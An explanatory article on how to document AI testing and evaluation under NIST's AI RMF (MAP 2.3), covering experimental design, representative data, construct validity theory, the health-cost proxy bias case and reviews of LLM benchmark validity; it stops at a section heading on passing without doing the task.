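# Documenting how AI systems are tested: experimental design, representative data and construct validity

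## What is a TEVV record, and what should it cover?

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are the activities that produce evidence about how an AI system behaves and whether it suits its purpose. A TEVV record is a written account of what the testers examined, why and how they examined it, what data they used, what they found and what limits the work has. The best-known call for such a record comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. Subcategory MAP 2.3 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, concerns the scientific quality of tests.

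Suppose a developer reports that its language model scored 90% on a benchmark of medical questions. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) A hospital is considering the model for a particular job: sorting the messages that patients send in, so that nurses read the urgent ones first. Before relying on the 90%, the hospital would want to know at least the following:

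- What ability do the testers take the score to show, and does sorting messages call for that ability?
- How many items did they use, who wrote them, and do they look anything like the messages patients write?
- Which version of the model did they test, with which prompts, settings and tools?
- Who or what decided that an answer was right?
- Did the model's training data contain the items, or close copies of them?
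- What do nurses score on the same items, or the software the hospital already has?
- How far would the score move on a second run, or with a different sample of questions?
- Who ran the test, and what did they stand to gain from a high score?

For this hospital, the first two questions might be enough to settle the matter, since multiple-choice exam questions bear little resemblance to patient messages. For another buyer, the training data could be decisive, but nobody can tell which question will matter most until someone has written down the answers.

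### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

The terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) overlap in everyday use, and AI developers use them inconsistently. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, arranges them in a hierarchy. Evaluation is the broad term and means using a documented method to find out whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation that checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is evaluation that checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining something measurable. For example, running a benchmark is testing, while interviewing nurses about the system is evaluation by another method.

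The acronym TEVV combines established terms from outside AI. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, and based its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment.

A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the hospital's specification requires its message sorter to label each message urgent or routine, respond within two seconds, and agree with the nurses' labels on at least 95% of 1,000 archived messages. Of those messages, 20 are urgent. A supplier delivers a program that labels every message routine. It responds instantly and agrees with the nurses on 980 of the 1,000 messages (98%), so it meets the specification. But it misses every urgent message, and the hospital bought it to find those.

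The fault here lies in the specification, so more verification would not have exposed it. NIST points out that validation requires additional knowledge of the use case, the context and the user's requirements. Different organisations often hold different parts of that knowledge. A model developer understands the model but seldom sees how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the job but lacks the developer's technical insight. The developer or the hospital can therefore rarely write a whole TEVV record alone.

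### The wording of MAP 2.3

The subcategory is a single sentence in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists the outcomes organisations should aim for. It begins "Scientific integrity and TEVV considerations are identified and documented", then names four areas they should cover: the design of experiments, the way the team gathers and chooses its data (including whether the data are available, representative and suitable), the trustworthiness of the system, and construct validation.

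Scientific integrity is the broadest of these terms. It means that testers settle their method before they see the results, report bad runs as well as good ones, and record enough detail for someone else to find their mistakes.

Experimental design is the plan for what the testers will compare, what they will hold constant, how many items and runs they will use, and how they will analyse the results. For the message sorter, a sensible design would have the system and the nurses label the same messages. The system's miss rate means little without a baseline, which is a result from people, an older system or chance to compare it with.

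Availability, representativeness and suitability are different properties of data. Data is available if the team can get it, given cost, law and privacy. It is representative to the extent that it matches the target population (all the cases about which the test should support a claim) on the features that affect performance. It is suitable if the team can use it to answer the question. The hospital's archive might be available and represent incoming messages almost perfectly, yet still be unsuitable because it contains the nurses' labels but no record of what happened to the patients afterwards. The hospital could use it to find out whether the system agrees with the nurses, but not whether either was right.

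NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the characteristics of trustworthy systems: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias controlled. Accuracy is part of validity and reliability, so a record that contains only an accuracy figure does not cover most of the list.

The last item is construct validation, which means gathering evidence that a test score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, such as medical reasoning or the urgency of a message. Testers measure it by choosing tasks and scoring rules that turn it into a number, a step known as operationalisation. The 90% claim, for instance, rests on the assumption that picking the right answer to an exam question is related to reasoning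 about patients. Under MAP 2.3, the organisation should write that assumption down and support it.

### What the Playbook adds

NIST expands on that single sentence with suggested actions in a companion, the AI RMF Playbook. The entry for MAP 2.3, in the *Map* chapter, warns that because the right data are hard to find, teams may "select datasets based more on accessibility and availability than on suitability". Old datasets that are reused can also lose their connection with the social setting and period that produced them. The hospital, for example, might be tempted to use a public set of exam questions because it is free and comes with an answer key, even though it concerns a different task.

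NIST also asks teams to document their constructs and "proxy targets". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. The Playbook entry highlights indices for things that nobody can observe, such as "hireability", "criminality" and "lendability". A dataset on criminality can hold arrests or convictions, but those depend partly on where the police patrol. For the message sorter, the time nurses took to call a patient back might seem a good proxy for urgency, but it also depends on how many nurses were on shift. NIST wants teams to name the proxy and also document how they infer causal relationships between the construct and the data that represent it, which is probably the hardest request in the entry.

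Another suggested action is to check that the organisation's processes "enable corroboration by independent evaluators". An organisation can do this without commissioning an outside evaluation, as long as an outsider could carry one out. This affects what the record should cover, because an outsider cannot repeat a test without the items (or supervised access to them), the exact model version, the prompts and settings, and the scoring rule.

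Beyond individual tests, NIST suggests that teams trace where their training and test data came from, explain how they treated missing or outlying data, and choose metrics that the people who make decisions with the system can interpret unambiguously. Teams should look for capabilities beyond those they planned for, and revisit earlier risk decisions if they find any. They should also keep checking that their assumptions about where people will use the system still hold.

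The entry's suggested actions mention experimental design and statistical techniques only in general terms. Its documentation questions are almost entirely about data, including who collected them, when and why, what errors they contain, and whether they still match operating conditions. An organisation could answer every question and still leave the reader of the 90% claim without the prompts, the number of runs or a baseline. NIST covers those details in separate guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2.

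### Why this belongs to planning

The framework has four functions. An organisation sets its policies and responsibilities under Govern, establishes the context of a particular system under Map, assesses and tracks the system's risks under Measure, and acts on what it has learned under Manage. The line about the quality of tests appears under Map rather than Measure, which makes sense because the choice of construct, data and design comes before any result and limits what the result can mean.

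NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of Map to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. A team that discovers at this stage that no suitable data exist can stop, or collect some, before running an uninformative test. Writing the plan first, with the main measure named, also prevents the team from quietly swapping that measure for a more flattering one.

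Results belong to Measure. There, NIST wants organisations to document the test sets, metrics and tools they used (MEASURE 2.1) and to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment (MEASURE 2.3, which is easy to confuse with MAP 2.3). They should show that the system is valid and reliable and document how far the findings generalise (MEASURE 2.5). They should also evaluate whether their TEVV metrics and processes were themselves effective (MEASURE 2.13), and under MEASURE 1.1 they document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Invented entries for the message sorter show how the two functions fit together:

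| Matter | Entry while planning (Map) | Entry after testing (Measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | The system and the nurses label the same 5,000 messages. The main result is the share of urgent messages missed. | The system missed 9 of 100 urgent messages; the nurses missed 6. |
| Data | Messages come from the past twelve months, from all clinics and all hours. The archive has none in Spanish. | The results do not extend to messages in Spanish. |
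| Trustworthiness | Performance should not differ much between age groups. | The system missed 5 of 25 urgent messages from patients over 75, and 4 of 75 from everyone else. |
| Construct | "Urgent" means that the patient needed care within a day. Two doctors judge this afterwards from the patient's chart. | The two doctors disagreed on 7% of the charts. |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column could not tell whether the hospital chose "share of urgent messages missed" before or after it saw the numbers, or what "urgent" meant.

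NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in whatever order helps them, and recommends going back and forth between them. For example, if the doctors had disagreed on 40% of the charts, the hospital would have had to return to its definition of urgency, and the record should show that it did.

### A voluntary framework under revision

The AI RMF is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, though separate laws require some developers to keep comparable records. The framework is also changing, as the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MAP 2.3 mentions none of these subjects, but MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.

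On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, version 2.0, for public comment. The draft is renamed the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Version 1.0, the source of the MAP 2.3 wording above, remains the last finished edition. A contract or policy that cites the subcategory by number should name the version.

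### The outline for a TEVV standard

NIST is also working towards a formal standard. Its 2025 outline is part of the Zero Drafts project, in which the agency writes a preliminary text with public input and then gives it to private-sector standards bodies. The TEVV draft would go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. NIST plans a general framework without detailed methods, because it thinks the field is moving too fast for them. Progress has been slow. On 30 July 2026 NIST still listed the TEVV text as an outline, while the project's other draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, had reached a full public version. In August the agency published a more practical draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can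 use to build their own assessments.

The outline is more specific than MAP 2.3 about documentation. NIST wants a record to explain how the team arrived at its objectives, how it defined and measured each characteristic, how it followed appropriate procedures, and how the applicability of the results may change over time or in a different environment. Methodology sections should be longer than other fields may need and should give reasons. Readers should learn what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain and how general the findings are, and why they prioritized one objective over another.

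One of NIST's examples in the outline shows how a narrow definition can undermine an evaluation. An organisation wants to evaluate the security of its AI system but operationalises security as a property of the model alone. Its findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they do not describe the security of the system, however carefully the organisation ran the tests.

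## What does it mean for a test to measure what it claims?

Decades before AI developers, psychologists encountered the problem in NIST's security example, where a test measures something narrower than its name suggests. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. Its main innovation was construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the theory behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), where they asked how anyone could show that a test measures something like anxiety.

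### A construct and its network

Testers already had two ways to justify a test. They could correlate its scores with a criterion, meaning an outcome they wanted to predict. For example, a test of arranging blocks is useful to an employer if it predicts good work, even if the employer doesn't care about the skill itself. They could also define a universe of items, such as all the words in a spelling syllabus, and draw the test from that. Both methods need a standard that everyone accepts, and anxiety has neither an accepted criterion nor an accepted universe of items.

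Cronbach and Meehl gave the hypothetical example of a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to use X to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat when they fail. More data can separate the two explanations. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which is the pattern to expect if X measures anxiety rather than ambition.

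Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs. The claim that a benchmark measures medical reasoning, for example, implies that experienced doctors will outscore first-year students, that rewording a question will barely change a model's answer, and that high-scoring models will do well on new cases. Any of these predictions could fail. Testers who cannot name such a prediction have nothing to validate, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that rationalization does not count as construct validation.

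The network is also why a definition has to come first. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

Validity on this account is a matter of degree, and testers can sometimes put bounds on it. For example, suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and scores on a supposed creativity test correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, roughly 0.60² = 36% of the variation does reflect it. This lower bound is tentative, because the test and the puzzle might share something irrelevant.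 Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation, a wide range that a test manual would hide by describing the test only as "validated".

This calculation is harder to apply to AI. Psychologists can compute correlations across hundreds of people, but a benchmark may have scores for perhaps a few dozen models. Many of these models were trained on similar text, and the stronger ones tend to do better on nearly everything, so high correlations are easy to find and the low ones needed to rule out rival explanations are scarce.

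### From the test to the reading of the score

Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treated the older kinds of validity as parts of construct validity. He argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a score and the actions they take because of it, not of the test itself.

Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow. For instance, a model answering multiple-choice medical questions never has to ask the patient for a missing detail. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires advanced reading, or too easy, as when the longest option is usually the right one. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas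 is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in US teaching standards.

This scheme divides evidence into six kinds. Testers ask whether the content is relevant and representative, whether test-takers use the mental processes the theory assumes, and whether the scoring rule fits the structure of the construct. They also ask whether results generalise across groups, settings and tasks, whether scores relate to other measures as expected, and what happens when people use the scores.

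Consequences are the contested item. In Messick's view, harm makes a test invalid only if it comes from one of the two threats. The test has a validity problem if the hospital's sorter fails older patients because the test contained few messages from them, but whether to cut night staff on the basis of a sound result is a question of policy. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" still covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Whatever the two are called, it makes sense to give them separate entries in a TEVV record, because evidence that a score reflects medical reasoning and evidence that the hospital should act on it usually come from different people.

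Messick's theory is hard to turn into a plan of work. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more usable procedure: write out the claims as an argument that runs from the test responses to the interpretation and use, then examine whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. For the 90% score on medical questions that the hospital was weighing, the argument might run as follows:

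1. The answer key is right, so the model answered 90% of these items correctly.
2. The items are a fair sample, so it would answer about 90% of similar exam questions correctly.
3. Answering exam questions draws on the same ability as judging patients' messages, so the model is good at judging messages.
4. That ability is high enough, and the errors tolerable enough, for the hospital to let the model sort them.

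Adding another thousand exam questions would strengthen step 2 but not step 3, where the argument is weakest. Testers may also overlook a step. Messick found such a gap in an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions, but not the assumption, built into the total score, that strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others.

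### Must the construct exist?

Some psychometricians reject much of this framework. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this causal account, correlations are at best a clue to validity. For example, larger models tend to both remember more and reason better, so scores on a benchmark that rewards only memory would still correlate with reasoning ability across models.

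The causal account is useful because it implies that testers should intervene. They can change something that should not matter, such as the names in a question, and see whether the score stays the same, or train a model in the relevant skill and see whether its score rises. Cronbach and Meehl already valued evidence of this kind. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test can still be said to measure intellectual functioning, but that claim is weak if only the scores rise.

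The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet, because nobody has established that a language model contains one thing that deserves the name "reasoning". A tester can avoid the question by claiming less, since Cronbach and Meehl allowed a construct to serve as a summary of behaviour across a group of tasks. But the tester then needs evidence for every new sort of task, and cannot appeal to an underlying ability to cover them. A record should state whether the tester is claiming an underlying ability or only summarising behaviour.

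Psychology's own practice is a poor model for testing AI systems. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### How the idea reached machine learning

Computer scientists usually judge a model by how well it predicts data it was not trained on. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that this skips the earlier question of whether the data represent the thing of interest. They proposed using a measurement model, a statistical description of how an unobservable quantity relates to the data.

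Even measuring height requires a measurement model. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement is *ĥₙ = h + εₙ*, where *εₙ* is the error. When the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements converges on *h*. But people overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more than women, so collecting more profiles makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. A researcher who uses recorded income as a measure of it assumes that income reflects status and that the record of income is accurate. The first assumption fails for an artist with great wealth but little income.

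Several well-known failures of automated scoring can be understood as failures to measure what the score claims to measure. One model rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and gave a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that fast, so the model was presumably measuring something else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It therefore counts false arrests and misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other risk tools would not expose this fault if those tools also rely on arrests.

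### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The best-documented case comes from US hospitals. Many use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex conditions join programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health records.

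They took all the primary care patients in certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without race, to produce a risk score *R* for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to their doctors for consideration. The researchers then asked whether the score meant the same thing for both groups, that is, whether

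E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

where *Y* is an outcome in the following year and E is its average among patients with the same score.

The equation roughly held when *Y* was cost but failed when *Y* was health. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients; in the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

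Both results follow from the developer's choice to train the algorithm to predict spending, although the programme was for people with great health needs. Spending depends on access to care and on how the health system treats people, as well as on illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate their needs. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

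Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulated random draw of patients with the same scores.

To see how much the proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict, and tested them on patients held out from training. These are the results for the patients whom each algorithm ranked in the top 3%:

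| Outcome the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, although all three look defensible as predictors. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

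Checking predictive accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost accurately. A written statement that "cost stands for need" would at least have given reviewers an assumption to challenge. Even the better proxies rest on assumptions that need testing. Hospitals wanted to find the patients whom extra nursing would help most, and those are not necessarily the sickest. A count of chronic conditions also relies on diagnoses, which people with poor access to care may never receive.

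### Four levels between an idea and a number

Teams can end up using a proxy like cost because they often choose a dataset without first defining the term they want to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that missing step by adapting a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. Its four levels are the background concept (everything people might mean by a term), the systematised concept (the explicit definition chosen for this purpose), the measurement instruments and the measurements. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses the same levels and treats validity problems as mismatches between them.

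Wallach and colleagues walk one construct through all four: how far an AI system's outputs demean social groups.

The background concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematise it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list language patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The team then counts how often each pattern occurs in an output. If *cₖ* is the count for pattern *k*, the total for that output is *c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ*. Simply adding the counts gives a comparison with a disease the same weight as one with an object, which is itself a judgement.

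The team builds instruments only after that. It chooses annotators (sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs pilots and sets a procedure for adding up the counts. The measurements are the numbers that result from applying these instruments to a sample of outputs.

Separating the levels lets people argue about the definition without understanding the software. It also shows where a fault lies. The systematised concept is deficient if its list omits common slurs, but if annotators overlook something on the list, such as comparisons with animals, the fault is in the instrument. Mathematical reasoning is an example of what happens without the separation. The MATH benchmark was designed with "problem-solving abilities" in mind, and FrontierMath with the contribution AI might make to mathematical research. Two models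 could rank differently on these benchmarks without either result being wrong.

The measure of demeaning text also shows how the main kinds of evidence work:

| Evidence | What the testers check | A result that would count against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Members of the groups review the list of patterns. | The list leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups? | The scores bear no relation to the prompts. |
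| Convergent | Do the annotators' counts agree with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns? | The two sets of counts differ widely. |
| Discriminant | How closely do the scores follow measures of hostility or negative sentiment? | They match so closely that the measure may detect only hostility. |
| Consequences | What happens when a developer uses the scores to suppress text? | The system stops helping members of the groups to write about their own lives. |

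Discriminant evidence has cast doubt on whether some mathematics benchmarks measure reasoning. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning.

Recent work has produced documents for applying the framework and extended it to new instruments. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) introduces a "concept spec", a structured list of patterns, and a worksheet for checking it. A pattern for demeaning text might be "equates [group] with [animal]", with permitted values for each slot. When an AI model replaces the human annotator, it becomes part of the instrument and needs its own validity evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's categories to such AI judges. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive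 Assessment* (2026) reports a validation of one AI judge, which gives six component judgements, supporting excerpts, its reasoning and a confidence score on each of nine dimensions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers tests of AI agents, where there can be several automated stages between the behaviour and the final score.

### Can any test measure general ability?

Many of the best-known AI scores are presented as measures of something broad, such as "language understanding" or "general intelligence". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite benchmark can represent general ability, because any dataset contains particular tasks that particular people chose, however broad its label.

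Their argument is strongest against claims that rest on a test's content. Testers need a defined set of tasks to sample from fairly. They can list the topics of a medical licensing exam, but nobody can list all intellectual tasks. The finite size of a test is a smaller problem, since a poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions. Some broad measures may also be valid without a full list of tasks, because construct validity was invented for that situation. The first standard for temperature was the feeling of heat, which a column of mercury looks nothing like. People came to trust thermometers over their own skin because the readings were more regular and fitted a growing body of physical law. People could come to trust a broad AI benchmark in a similar way, but it would need a record of successful predictions about very different tasks, including tasks its makers had not foreseen.

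Others would accept a test if it predicts outcomes that matter, without settling what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anastasi, who wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". They replied that test users often face situations where nobody has yet measured the correlation, so they need some general idea of what the score means. AI buyers are often in that position, since new models and new uses keep appearing. A correlation across last year's models may also stop holding once developers train for the benchmark, much as coaching can raise a pupil's score without improving the pupil's schoolwork. The hospital algorithm did predict an outcome that mattered to insurers, but deciding which outcome should matter raised the question of the construct again.

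Prediction is enough when the user can directly observe the outcome of interest under stable conditions. A hospital that counts the urgent messages its sorter misses in its own clinics does not need to claim that the system has "medical reasoning". Claims that use broad labels still face the burden that Raji and colleagues describe, and few benchmarks meet it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. That judgment seems too harsh for a benchmark used only to compare two versions of one model on a fixed task, but fair when a company uses the score to advertise general intelligence.

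### What the record must state

The record should begin with a definition of what the test claims to measure, specific enough for someone to disagree with. The hospital's definition of "urgent", a need for care within a day, is specific enough. The test's scope might be written messages in English from adult patients. The record should state exclusions just as carefully, because readers tend to assume that a familiar word has its usual meaning. Here, it would say that the test did not cover phone calls or photographs of symptoms.

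If the construct has parts, the record should name them and explain how they combine. Urgent messages might be about physical emergencies, mental health crises or dangerous medication mistakes. A sorter that misses every mental health crisis could still have a low overall miss rate if such messages are rare, so the hospital should report a miss rate for each type or justify reporting only the overall rate.

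The last element is the argument from score to claim, including the evidence for each step and a statement of which step is weakest. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but that high-stakes uses call for more. They also say testers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. If the hospital next wants to use its sorter in a children's clinic, its definition may still apply, but it would need to check validity again because its existing evidence came from adults.

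## Do current AI benchmarks measure what they claim?

Few benchmarks come with a record like the one just described. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Other researchers have analysed the scores or checked the tests item by item. Several groups have done such checks in software engineering, where the best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, turned out to be much less sound than its name suggests.

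### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then removed another 77. In a check against human judgement on 50 articles, the model had kept eight of the nine relevant ones and two irrelevant ones.

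One main reviewer read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about the construct, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. For 46 papers, two reviewers did this independently. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale called Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the share of answers on which they agreed and *k* is the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time. That is only moderate, so differences of a few points between the following figures mean little.

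| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the construct | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Selects items only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Selects items partly by convenience | 27.0% |
| Selects items at least partly at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

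The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions concern disputed constructs, such as harmlessness. At least in part, 39.3% of the papers relied on convenience sampling, which means taking items that are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers, where LLMs struggle.

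The reviewers rarely found authors claiming more than their definitions allowed, judging the claims consistent with the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Most of the problems arose earlier, when authors defined the construct and chose tasks to represent it.

The review ends with a checklist for benchmark makers. Its eight headings cover defining the construct, keeping unrelated skills from affecting the score, sampling items representatively, explaining any reuse of older datasets, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing errors and justifying the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They approve of its clear definition and newly written items, but it has no held-out items and no error analysis. They also want a better account of how solving these problems relates to "logical reasoning"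 in general. They suggest that benchmark makers attach the completed checklist to their papers and explain every checklist item they skip. Those explanations would probably be the most useful part for someone deciding whether to rely on the benchmark.

A review like this can show only what authors reported, not whether their benchmarks work. A paper may omit a definition even though its benchmark's items are excellent, or satisfy the whole checklist even though its answer key is faulty. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, FrontierCode.

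### Looking for abilities in the scores

Benchmark scores can provide convergent and discriminant evidence. For instance, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography trivia benchmark. Kearns (2025) turns this idea into a statistical model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Psychologists usually approach the problem with factor analysis, which assumes that

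*B* = *LF* + *E*.

Here *B* is the table of scores, *F* is each AI model's level on a few hidden abilities, *L* is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *E* is error specific to one test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Because bigger LLMs do better on almost everything, factor analysis tends to produce one dominant "ability" that may be little more than model size. Kearns suspects this happened in a study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores and named it "Artificial General Ability".

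Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict a model's score from its size or the computation used to train it. A newer version replaces size with a few summary numbers extracted from the model's other benchmark scores. These numbers are meant to represent the model's abilities, but the method has no error term, so they also include the quirks of individual tests.

Kearns combines the two approaches in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It works in three steps:

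1. Adjust the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped way in which they rise with size. If a question has *m* options, blind guessing earns *c* = 1/*m*. Each score *B* becomes *B′* = *β* + (1/*α*) log[(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)], where *α* and *β* describe how steeply the curve rises and where. With two options, a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection, so the logarithm is zero.
2. Let size influence ability. A model with *n* parameters has ability *w* log *n* + *ε*, where *w* is the effect of size on that ability and *ε* is whatever size does not explain.
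3. Let the abilities, plus an error for each test, produce the adjusted scores, as in ordinary factor analysis.

Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on openly available models. The results covered 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the subtasks shared, and scores on this factor rose with model size. The new statistical model instead found three substantial factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, semantic intuition with some reasoning, and reasoning over many steps.

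The results don't quite establish Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. A version of the model with the S-curve adjustment but no size term produced nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment apparently broke up the dominant factor. The evidence for including size in the model is also mixed. The version without it reproduces the data slightly better, but the version with it scores better on AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise complexity.

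Kearns also hid one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new model, 1.473 for the newer kind of scaling law and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask on ordering events in time.

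The error term can absorb a quirk of one subtask, but not something that raises all 19 scores together, such as training on a copy of the whole collection. The 4,395 models are also not all independent. Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns excluded only those with missing results. Although the method cannot show that a label such as "reasoning" or "knowledge" is right, it is still a useful check on a developer who advertises separate scores for the two. The developer should be able to show that the scores vary separately once model size is taken into account.

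### Passing without doing the task

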